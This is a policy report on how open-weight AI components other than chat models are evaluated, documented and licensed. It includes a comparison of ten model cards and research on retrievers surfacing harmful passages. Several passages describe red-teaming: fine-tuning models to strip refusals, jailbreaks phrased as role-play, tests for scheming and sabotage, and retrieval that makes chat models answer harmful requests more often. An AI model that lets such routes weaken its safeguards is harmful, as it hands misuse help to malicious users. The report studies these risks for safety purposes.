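# Release norms for open-weight AI components other than chat models

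## What are auxiliary AI components, and what checks do open-weight chat models get?

An auxiliary AI component is a model, other than a general chat model, that does one job inside a larger system. Some turn speech into text or text into speech, while others search documents, recognise speakers or design proteins. Developers publish many of them as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

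Debate about whether models are safe to publish has mostly concerned chat models, and the more careful developers of those models now run fairly elaborate checks before release. They designed these checks for systems that will discuss almost anything with anyone. It is unclear how many of the checks a speech transcriber needs, or whether a protein-design model needs additional ones.

### The models inside a voice assistant

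Suppose an employee asks her company's voice assistant how much parental leave she can take, and the assistant looks for the answer in the company's files. Six models might handle the request.

A transcriber converts the recording of her question to text. An embedding model then turns that text into a vector, a list of often several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The company has already run the same model over every passage in its files and stored the results, so the system searches by comparing the question's vector with the stored ones. The comparison usually uses cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a document vector d is (q · d) / (|q| |d|), the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the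 same direction. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps a hundred.

Some of those hundred passages will be useless. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, and compressing a passage into one vector loses detail, so the vector for a rule about contractor leave may be very close to the vector for a rule about staff leave. A reranker addresses this by processing the question and one passage together and scoring how well the passage answers the question. The system then reorders the passages by score. The reranker has to run once for every question-passage pair, which would be far too slow for a whole archive but is quick enough for a hundred candidates.

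The language model receives the question along with the top few passages from the search step, and writes the answer. Engineers call this set-up retrieval-augmented generation. A safety classifier takes in the question, the draft answer or both, and outputs a label or a probability, for instance that the text encourages self-harm. The system blocks text that scores too high. Finally, the speech synthesiser turns the written answer into sound. Many synthesisers can also do voice cloning, which starts from a short recording of someone talking. A voice encoder turns the recording into numbers that specify the voice, and the synthesiser uses them to speak in that voice.

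Only the language model in this chain can hold a conversation, but other components can be built from chat models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, mentions that OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning (further training) its own open-weight chat model, gpt-oss. Someone who downloads such a component may be able to restore the chat model's general abilities with more training. A small model built only for transcription has no such abilities to restore.

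Specialist scientific models are components too, in the sense that a researcher or a piece of software uses them for one step of a longer job. The most relevant here are biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological objects. A structure predictor uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape. A design model does roughly the reverse, proposing sequences that ought to have a shape or function the user wants. Genome models take in stretches of DNA and either score how plausible a variant is or generate new DNA. Any hazard from these tools comes from what a laboratory could make with the output, whereas a bad score from a reranker causes harm inside the software.

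### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output for a given input. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes what happens when a developer makes them widely available. Users can customise the model by fine-tuning it, merging it with others or compressing it, which takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital can keep patient data on its own computers. The developer can no longer see who is using the model or cut off their access.

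Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A developer can take the files down from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but people who already have them can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral AI first released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that there is also no way to ensure existing copies receive safety updates. A developer who keeps a model closed, however, can still release its weights later.

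Releasing a model's weights removes most ordinary safeguards. Monitoring, filtering classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally after release, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but it is fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how malicious users can remove this training by fine-tuning the model, or delete the code that prevents harmful use.

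A company has several options between keeping a model in-house and publishing it outright. With hosted access, users send inputs over the internet and receive outputs while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can also host fine-tuning, so customers can adapt the model without holding a copy. Under managed access, the company gives the model only to users it has checked, with stricter checks for riskier models. With a gated download, users get the weights themselves, but only if they have an account, accept terms or obtain approval. The most open option is an unrestricted download.

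Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available, because until then the developer can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. Gated downloads don't fall clearly on either side of this boundary. The developer knows who downloaded the weights, which is of some use, but afterwards depends on licence terms that NTIA considers hard to enforce. Thinking Machines favours hosted fine-tuning, which it thinks provides most of the benefits of openness at a lower risk than publishing weights. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such a service, Tinker.

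Staged release means widening access in steps and gathering evidence at each one. The technology analyst firm RedMonk (2026) recounts that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, over worries that included spam and racist output. OpenAI published the weights nine months later. The practice has come back with stronger models. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to more users through hosted access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

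People who are allowed to download a model may not be able to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before adding a server. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. Most transcribers, embedding models and rerankers also run on inexpensive hardware. This affects how far a release can be reversed, because NTIA expects large and heavily used models to rely on commercial data centres, which can be sent legal takedown requests. A component that runs on a laptop doesn't need a data centre, so if it turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would have fewer ways to stop its use than they would for a giant chat model.

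### Model cards and marginal risk

Two ideas recur in almost every discussion of whether to publish a model. The simpler is the model card, a document released with the model that states its uses, tests, limits and risks. Even a developer who keeps everything else closed can write one. Model cards vary a lot in quality. When Thinking Machines published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, the programmer Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that its card was much shorter than those American AI labs usually issue, and that the accompanying note on training data contained almost nothing of interest.

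Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other means already allow. If a student can already find a piece of information with a search engine, a model that repeats it adds little. The authors of the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus by early 2025 that this was the right way to judge openness. NTIA gave the idea an unusually exact form, under which a risk counts as marginal only if it meets all of these conditions:

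- It is greater for a model with public weights than for the same kind of model with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, and from AI models outside the class of large "dual-use foundation models" that the report was about, for instance those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

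The condition about smaller models is odd when applied to components. A typical embedding model has well under 10 billion parameters, so this scheme treats it as part of the baseline for measuring the danger of a large model. That was a sensible choice for a report on large models, but it means the best-known official definition of marginal risk offers no direct way to judge a small component. Anyone who wants to use the definition for that purpose has to pick a new baseline, such as other components of the same type or whatever people used before such components existed.

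The concept has weaknesses even in the setting it was designed for. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. NTIA adds that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. I think accumulation is the more serious problem.

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one even though each release looks harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.

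### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling is a useful comparison for components because it is a recent open-weight model whose developer explained the decision to release it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that accepts text, images and audio and produces text. It has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time. The company published the weights on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

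Inkling was not among the world's most capable models, so Thinking Machines first asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. The company thought Inkling could add risk even without new dangerous capabilities, because its handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing ones easier to use.

The internal tests ran on three tracks:

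- Dangerous dual-use fields, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and offensive hacking. Testers looked at what the model knew and at whether it could put the knowledge to work in realistic settings.
- Broad misuse, from direct requests for harmful content to harmful behaviour while the model was operating software tools.
- Harmful prompts paired with innocent look-alikes, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. The pairing exposes a model that refuses too much as well as one that refuses too little.

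On every track Thinking Machines found results in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out CBRN and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Thinking Machines reports that none of them identified a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow.

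The remaining step was adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model before release to see what it can do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines trained variants of Inkling and its smaller sibling, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the dual-use tests on them. The variants gave no new help with CBRN or hacking tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. This step matters more than the published safety scores, because those scores measure the model with its safeguards in place, and a malicious user would remove the safeguards. On FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts, compared with 36.0% to 77.6% for the five other open-weight models tested.

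The company concluded from this that release was unlikely to add material risk. But it reported that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions, and it advised people building on the model to add a separate classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard. Part of the safety case for a large chat model therefore depends on an auxiliary component.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the company was previewing Inkling-Small, the smaller model, and withholding its weights until testing was done. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 30 July.

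Neither the company's post nor the Inkling card gives scores for the CBRN and hacking tests, so outsiders cannot check whether the results were "comparable". The fine-tuning was also fairly mild. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not teaching the model new dangerous skills, which a determined group might attempt. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers used web browsing to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology, and practice challenges to do the same in hacking. Even then, the model did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

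OpenAI also let outsiders criticise the method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, and METR judged that the company had at least partly dealt with each of the six most urgent. One of those six was to run further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that the decision seemed to depend heavily on.

Some of this procedure doesn't apply to components. A reranker outputs a score and never refuses anything, so there are no refusals to strip out. Testing a transcriber for scheming would be pointless. Two questions still apply to components, namely what the release adds to what people can already get and what a hostile user could turn the model into. For a voice synthesiser or a protein-design model, the second question might take as much work to answer as it did for Inkling.

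### How many developers do this

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers mostly inherited their tests from closed models and that those tests miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for what they call proportional evaluation, and compare them with what developers did for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, while most met none.

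Inkling came out too late to be in the sample, and a single review with its own criteria could be too strict. But other experts have a similar impression. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, and calls this "currently uncommon in practice". It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. The US government does not seem to make up for the missing checks, since its voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press.

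This matters more because the best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months since January 2026.

Asking for components to get "the same scrutiny as frontier chat models" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the recommended practice, something like the Inkling assessment with the scores attached, or it could mean the usual practice. A developer who releases an embedding model with no adversarial testing is already close to the usual practice, so only the recommended practice is much use as a standard of comparison.

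### A framework limited to the frontier

In 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, published the most detailed attempt to write that practice down for open weights. The framework, by Tse and colleagues, covers the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to what happens after release, and asks developers to weigh four factors together. Three determine how much risk a release creates: where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, and what capabilities someone could extract from it by fine-tuning. The fourth is how much harm society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in one year but not in another.

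The outcome is one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation, provided the risk stays acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. Tse and colleagues cite the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staging, but Z.AI staff were among the contributors, so the company is describing its own conduct. A model in the red zone stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, for instance in the training data, the tools a model can use or how it is released.

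The framework covers only open-weight general-purpose models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the current frontier. The stated reason for this limit is to avoid "imposing frictions on the broader open ecosystem". For releases well below the frontier, the framework recommends simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

This definition reasonably exempts most components. A reranker is neither general-purpose nor near the frontier in any dangerous capability, and outside testing of thousands of small models would cost a lot for little benefit. The definition works less well for components that meet only half of it. A biological tool could be the best in the world at designing a certain kind of protein and still fall outside the framework because it can't do anything else.

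Components also affect the safety of the models that the framework covers. One of the most durable defences that Tse and colleagues describe is filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. They concede that the model can still use dangerous information that a retrieval step supplies later.

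## What do developers of components test and disclose at release?

Developers of components usually publish detailed scores for how well a model does its job but very little about how it could cause harm. Ten official model cards for well-known components contain no scores from tests for misuse or harmful content, and only two of them discuss a specific way someone might abuse the model. Inkling's card left out the results for weapons and hacking but still included more safety information than these cards did.

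### Ten model cards

The sample covers the main kinds of component and favours prominent developers with official model cards. It is illustrative and can't support estimates for components in general. Some of the models are very widely downloaded, including the transcription model Whisper large-v3-turbo, with about 7.8 million downloads in a month on Hugging Face, and the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with 7 million.

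The sources for embedding models are Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card*, the card for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, and *BGE-M3* by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI's card accompanies an earlier training stage of BGE-M3 but also describes the finished model. The rerankers are Qwen3-Reranker-8B, also by Qwen, and NVIDIA's *llama-nemotron-rerank-1b-v2* (2026). OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* and the card for Cohere Transcribe, by the Canadian company Cohere, cover transcription. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* and the card for Kyutai TTS, by the laboratory Kyutai, cover speech synthesis, and both developers are French. The biological tool is the genome model in *Evo 2* by Arc Institute, a research organisation in California.

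The licences of four models appear outside the main text of their cards. Willison's *Qwen3 Embedding* gives Apache 2.0 for both Qwen models. MTEB's *BAAI/bge-m3*, an entry on a leaderboard for embedding models, gives the MIT licence for BGE-M3, as does the European Open Source AI Index's *Whisper* for OpenAI's transcription model.

| Component | Licence and gate | Stated misuse risks | Safety tests with results | Training data described | Prohibited uses |
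|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 300M, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemma terms; log in and click to accept | Malicious use in general, no examples | None | About 320 billion tokens of web text, code and synthetic data, with filtering | In a separate Gemma policy |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, Qwen, June 2025 | Apache 2.0; no gate shown | None | None | None | None |
| BGE-M3, BAAI, February 2024 | MIT; no gate shown | None | None | Some datasets named | None |
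| Qwen3-Reranker-8B, Qwen, June 2025 | Apache 2.0; no gate shown | None | None | None | None |
| llama-nemotron-rerank-1b-v2, NVIDIA, February 2026 | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.2 licence; no gate shown | None specific | None | About 800,000 samples from question-answering collections | Refers to the licences |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo, OpenAI, September 2024 | MIT; no gate shown | Surveillance; recognising individuals | None for misuse; notes uneven accuracy, with figures in a paper | Total hours only | None binding; advises against several uses |
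| Cohere Transcribe, Cohere, March 2026 | Apache 2.0; gated | None | None for misuse; error rates and a human preference test | Languages, but no sources | None |
| *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral AI, March 2026 | CC BY-NC 4; no gate shown | Tells users to avoid misuse, no examples | None | Only the sources of the preset voices | Commercial use; violating others' rights |
| Kyutai TTS, Kyutai, undated | CC BY 4.0; no gate shown | Voice cloning, by implication | Watermarks failed in early experiments; no figures | 2.5 million hours of public audio | None |
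| Evo 2, Arc Institute, undated | Apache 2.0; no gate shown | None | None | "Trillions of DNA tokens" | None |

"None" means only that the card has no such information. The developer may still have run a test, whether or not they described it elsewhere.

Developers put a lot of work into measuring these models. Google DeepMind tested EmbeddingGemma on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of search and classification tasks, at four vector lengths and several levels of compression. Shortening the vectors from 768 numbers to 128 lowered the average multilingual score from 61.15 to 58.23. On the multilingual tasks alone, Qwen compares its embedding models with nine others. NVIDIA includes a comparison on long documents in which a pair of its own models lost to BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, with a recall of 70.69% among the top five results against 71.39%.

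For transcription models, accuracy is partly a safety matter. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Cohere reports an average of 5.42% across eight English test sets, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. But the measure counts every misheard word equally, whether or not it changes the meaning, and an average can hide an occasional invented sentence. Both developers warn that their models sometimes output words nobody said. Cohere describes its model as "eager to transcribe", even when the sound isn't speech, and suggests running a speech detector first. Neither model card gives a rate for invented text.

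OpenAI's card has the fullest discussion of misuse. OpenAI warns that cheap, accurate transcription could help more people build surveillance systems, and that Whisper may be able to recognise some individuals without further training. It also says that the cost of transcription probably isn't what limits surveillance projects, but it makes this marginal-risk argument in a single sentence and gives no evidence. OpenAI adds that fine-tuning might bring out other abilities, such as classifying speakers, which it had not robustly evaluated. Adversarial fine-tuning would be one way to test for these abilities.

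At least four of the ten models began as language models. Google DeepMind built EmbeddingGemma from Gemma 3, NVIDIA started from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and both Qwen models come from Qwen3 base models. Qwen's reranker still works much like its parent. The software gives it a question, a passage and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", then converts the model's raw scores for those two words, y and n, into a relevance score:

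relevance = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

None of the four cards reports whether fine-tuning could turn the component back into a general text generator. The omission probably matters little for these models, because their parent models are also public. Someone who restored the reranker's ability to write would gain roughly what they could already get from Qwen3-8B-Base. The omission would matter more if a developer built a component from a powerful model whose weights it had not released.

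### What the cards leave out

Evo 2 illustrates that a missing entry on a model card proves little about what the developer did or disclosed elsewhere. The file list for Arc Institute's *evo2_40b_base*, a version with 40 billion parameters, shows 80.7 gigabytes of data and a card of 1.19 kilobytes. The main Evo 2 card refers readers to a code repository and a paper for details, and does not mention biological risk. But the institute's website announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, states that its scientists excluded pathogens of humans and other complex organisms from the training data and ensured the model would not give productive answers to queries about them. NVIDIA also publishes longer documentation for the same models, including the datasets and how their creators collected them.

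Whisper's card has "No information provided" under the heading for training data, although an earlier paragraph mentions more than five million hours of labelled audio. OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, the card for the parent model, breaks this down into one million hours with loosely matched transcripts and four million transcribed by an older Whisper model. Neither card identifies the source of the recordings. The inconsistency in the first card may have arisen because Hugging Face staff wrote part of it and copied other parts from an earlier card.

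Technical reports fill some of the other gaps. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) outlines training stages that Qwen's model cards omit: large-scale unsupervised training, then supervised fine-tuning on selected data, with a step that merges several models. BAAI's main page for BGE-M3 links to the fine-tuning data.

A developer may therefore have taken a precaution that the model card doesn't mention. An engineer choosing between two genome models is likely to open the card but may never find the announcement, and so may not learn about the precaution. One sentence and a link in the Evo 2 card would fix most of this problem.

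### Audits of model cards

Larger studies suggest that thin risk documentation is normal on Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but more than half of all models did not. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

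*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, an undated analysis on a researcher's website, found that the share of cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years. The share of repositories that list training data in the card's machine-readable header fell from 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about 30%. Three of the ten cards in the sample, from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and OpenAI, have a recognisable section on risks or wider effects. That rate is slightly higher, as one might expect from large companies, but ten cards are too few for a reliable comparison.

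More recent work has not produced a clearly better number. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examines documentation and compliance problems on the site, which by then hosted more than 750,000 models. *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face* (2025) tracks which header fields developers filled in between February 2024 and March 2025, mainly to help people find models.

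These audits have two limits for judging components. Their published headline figures combine chat models with everything else, so a low rate for the whole site could hide a higher or lower one for, say, speech synthesisers. They also mostly check whether a section exists. EmbeddingGemma would pass because its card has a heading for ethical considerations and risks. The section recommends monitoring for bias and mentions "malicious applications of embeddings" without giving an example. An auditor would have to read it to find that Google DeepMind reports no test results there for any of these risks.

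### What licences, use policies and gates can enforce

Most of the ten licences have nothing to do with safety. Apache 2.0 and MIT, which cover six of the models, allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the files, with conditions mostly about keeping notices. The two speech synthesisers have Creative Commons licences. Kyutai's requires attribution, and Mistral AI's also forbids commercial use, a condition that the model inherits from recordings used for its preset voices. Mistral AI nevertheless suggests using the model in call centres, financial services and sales, so a business that did so would presumably need some other arrangement with the company.

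Google DeepMind is the only one of these developers whose card refers to a dedicated policy on prohibited uses. The company can cite that policy to demand that a known business stop a prohibited use, and a business with lawyers and a reputation to protect will usually comply. But the policy doesn't help the company detect breaches on people's own computers, and it is unlikely to deter someone committing fraud, who is already breaking more serious rules than a licence. OpenAI acknowledges in Whisper's card that after release "it is impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

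Terms can also be unclear to people who want to obey them. NVIDIA's card lists the NVIDIA Open Model License for its reranker, but *Llama Nemotron Rerank 1B v2*, NVIDIA's page for a packaged version, lists the NVIDIA Community Model License. Both pages add Meta's Llama 3.2 licence because NVIDIA started from a Meta model. A company that fine-tuned the reranker and sold the result would need to work out which of these terms it had to pass on.

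A gated download records who agreed to which terms. To get EmbeddingGemma from its official page, a user logs in to Hugging Face and accepts Google's licence. The site processes the request immediately, and nobody asks what the user plans to do with the model. The gate covers only that page. Another Hugging Face account hosts a copy with Google DeepMind's card and no visible acceptance notice, and Ollama's *embeddinggemma* offers the model with a single command through a popular tool for running models locally. These copies may be legitimate, but they leave Google DeepMind's record of downloads incomplete.

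A gate combined with a permissive licence is weaker still. Dell's model catalogue lists Cohere's transcriber as gated, with access on request, and licensed under Apache 2.0. Anyone who obtains the model may therefore pass it on to people who never requested access. OpenASR's *cohere transcribe 03 2026* is a third-party repackaging, which the licence permits.

Gated access can be more effective when someone checks the applicants and the licence forbids redistribution, as in managed access for biological tools. Even then, one approved user could leak the weights. Kyutai limited voice cloning to voices whose numerical descriptions it had computed in advance, a restriction that doesn't depend on users keeping a promise.

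### Partnership on AI's guidance

Current practice is not the only available standard. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, civil-society groups and academics, has published advice that varies with the model. In Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer picks one of three levels of capability and one of four types of release, and receives a list of practices to match. The levels are:

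- *Specialized Narrow Purpose*, for models with a tightly limited task and a lower potential for harm. The example is music generation.
- *Advanced Narrow and General Purpose*, for models that can produce convincing synthetic content or assist with impersonation or with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The examples include text-to-speech, scientific models and chatbots.
- *Paradigm-shifting or Frontier*, for general-purpose models well beyond the current state of the art.

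Partnership on AI advises developers whose model fits more than one level to choose the higher one. Voxtral, Kyutai TTS and Evo 2 all seem to belong on the middle level with ordinary chatbots, regardless of their size. Partnership on AI thus doesn't assume that a narrow model is harmless. The framework by Tse and colleagues doesn't make this distinction, since it covers only general-purpose models near the frontier.

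It is less clear where embedding models, rerankers and transcribers belong, because they are not among the examples. A reranker seems to fit the lowest level. An embedding model also has a narrow task, but people use it in almost every kind of software, and one supposed sign of a low-level model is that its abilities are "less applicable across contexts". The placement of the music example is also questionable, because a good music generator produces audio that listeners may not be able to tell from a human recording, which is a criterion for the middle level.

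The demands do shrink for narrow models, though not by as much as one might expect. For an openly released model on the lowest level, the suggested minimum still includes:

- looking for malicious uses, and probing for new risks with techniques such as red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm
- testing for fairness, harmful outputs and foreseeable unintended uses
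- publishing a "key ingredient list", which can cover computing power, parameters, architecture and the approach to training data
- disclosing test methods and results, along with gaps in the testing.

Beyond the minimum, Partnership on AI recommends checking whether users could undo the safety features through further training, and adopting a licence that prohibits harmful applications. It also suggests "lightweight" monitoring of public feedback after release.

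Many of these items apply only as appropriate to the model's domain and task, so a reranker's developer could reasonably skip much of the list, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer had complied. The disclosure items are easier to check. Of the five embedding and reranking cards, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's come closest to meeting them, with the model's size and origin, a description of the training data and some limitations. Neither includes misuse test results or a statement that the developer ran no such test. Large companies now provide less for simple components than even the lightest level of this guidance calls for.

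### The cost of documentation for small teams

Raising the standard could discourage some developers from publishing. Someone who has adapted an embedding model to a rare language, for example, might decide that releasing it isn't worth the trouble. Volunteers and small research groups publish many of the components on Hugging Face, and they have the least time for paperwork. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) notes that informal, scattered groups may find it hard to agree on tests and documentation standards, that broad evaluations take effort and money, and that these communities may worry that strict risk disclosure will drive users away. That worry gives developers a reason to leave the risk section blank, because a model that lists its risks can look worse than a rival that doesn't.

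The usual reply is that a short, standard card takes little work, and NVIDIA's reranker card suggests what one could look like. It ends with four small tables on bias, explainability, privacy and safety, with 24 fields in total, many answered in a word or two. NVIDIA entered "None" under measures to reduce unwanted bias. That answer required no test and is more useful to a customer than a missing section. A developer who knows the model could probably complete a form like this in an afternoon. The EU's AI Act already encourages model cards for open-source components.

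One field in NVIDIA's form is for whether the model has met "prescribed quality standards", and the answer is "Yes", with no indication of which standards. A better form for components would let developers answer "not tested" and include a link with each "yes". It could also have a field for the model the component came from, since that model's licence and abilities may carry over. For an embedding model or a reranker, a page of such answers might be enough. For a speech synthesiser or a biological tool, the tests would cost more than the form, and a small team could lack the money for them.

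But cost doesn't explain the gaps in the sample of ten. Alibaba, BAAI, Mistral AI and the Arc Institute published the model cards with the least information about risk, and all four had the resources to train their models.

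## What harm can an embedding model or a reranker do?

An embedding model or a reranker can make harmful material easier to find, and an embedding model's vectors can reveal the text they encode. The developers' model cards contain no tests for either hazard, but academic researchers have measured both. Their results suggest that the danger depends mostly on what a collection contains and who can access it. Withholding the weights of one more embedding model would do little to reduce the danger.

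### How the two models rank passages

An embedding model ranks passages by the angle between vectors. With just two numbers in each vector, the cosine similarity of a query q and a passage d is:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂) / (√(q₁² + q₂²) × √(d₁² + d₂²))

Suppose someone searches a household manual for "how to descale a kettle", and the model turns this query into (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The manual has three passages:

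| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing limescale from a kettle | (5, 12) | (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| The history of the electric kettle | (12, 5) | (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |
| Changing a bicycle tyre | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) | 0 |

The system returns the limescale passage first. Only a vector's direction affects its score, so (10, 24) would get the same score as (5, 12).

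Suppose the user wants to descale the kettle without vinegar, and the manual has one passage on vinegar and another on citric acid. The embedding model computed both passage vectors before the user asked the question. The vinegar passage may well rank first because it has so much in common with the query. A reranker processes the query and the passage as one piece of text, so it can connect "without vinegar" in the query to "vinegar" in the passage and give that passage a lower score.

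Developers train embedding models and rerankers for relevance. Their scores don't measure whether a passage is dangerous, private or false, so bomb-making instructions can score highly when someone searches for them.

### Finding harmful passages

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested how well embedding models find answers to malicious requests. They took 520 such requests from AdvBench, a standard set of prompts for testing chat models, and had a language model with little safety training write a passage answering each one. They mixed these passages into a large collection from English Wikipedia and measured how often six retrievers, which are embedding models used for search, found the right passage. For comparison, they also measured how often each retriever found the answers to ordinary factual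 questions.

| Retriever | Built on a large language model | Right harmful passage ranked first | Right harmful passage in top five | Ordinary question answered by first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | No | 15.96% | 34.42% | 44.52% |
| Contriever | No | 50.19% | 71.92% | 40.58% |
| LLM2Vec | Yes | 61.35% | 81.92% | 50.91% |
| NV-Embed | Yes | 59.04% | 78.46% | 59.61% |
| Promptriever | Yes | 49.23% | 78.08% | 50.22% |
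| BGE-en-icl | Yes | 52.69% | 78.46% | 62.66% |

Four of the six models ranked the right passage first for more than half of the malicious requests. Five ranked a harmful passage first, though not always the right one, for over 90% of requests.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had safety training, but that training transferred poorly to search. This isn't very surprising, because an embedding model can't refuse in words as a chat model can. It returns a vector for any text, and the search system then looks for the nearest passages.

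The newer retrievers can also follow detailed instructions. BehnamGhader and colleagues wrote ten passages on each of 50 harmful topics, varying details such as the materials involved, and queried Promptriever for each variant. The matching passage ranked about second on average. A user who has only certain materials could therefore find a version that uses them.

A retriever can also pass what it finds to a chat model. BehnamGhader and colleagues gave three chat models up to ten passages chosen by NV-Embed, and all three gave harmful answers more often than without the passages. Even for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, a safety classifier flagged 67.12% of the answers when the model was given ten passages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) likewise found that harmful answers were most common when a retrieved document contained the harmful answer. But a user who can search the collection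 could read these passages without a chat model, so the chat model mainly adds convenience, such as a summary or answers to follow-up questions.

### What this adds to ordinary search

An embedding model can only find harmful passages that are already in the collection, because it doesn't supply any facts. A chat model, by contrast, may have learned dangerous information in training and can explain it to someone who has no documents.

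BehnamGhader and colleagues also left out the most useful comparison, running the same malicious requests through a keyword search, so their results don't show how much the embedding models helped. Each harmful passage directly answered one request and probably shared many words with it, which would suit a keyword search well. Keyword search also seems to be stronger than people tend to assume, since BM25, a keyword method, narrowly beat NVIDIA's model on long documents.

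A second possible baseline is an older embedding model. Contriever, which dates from about 2022, ranked the right harmful passage first for 50.19% of requests. Switching to LLM2Vec, the best of the six, adds about 11 percentage points. If the user reads the top five results, the gain is 10 points, from 71.92% to 81.92%. These improvements are real, but someone with a malicious request and a suitable collection could already get most of this performance from a model that has been public for years.

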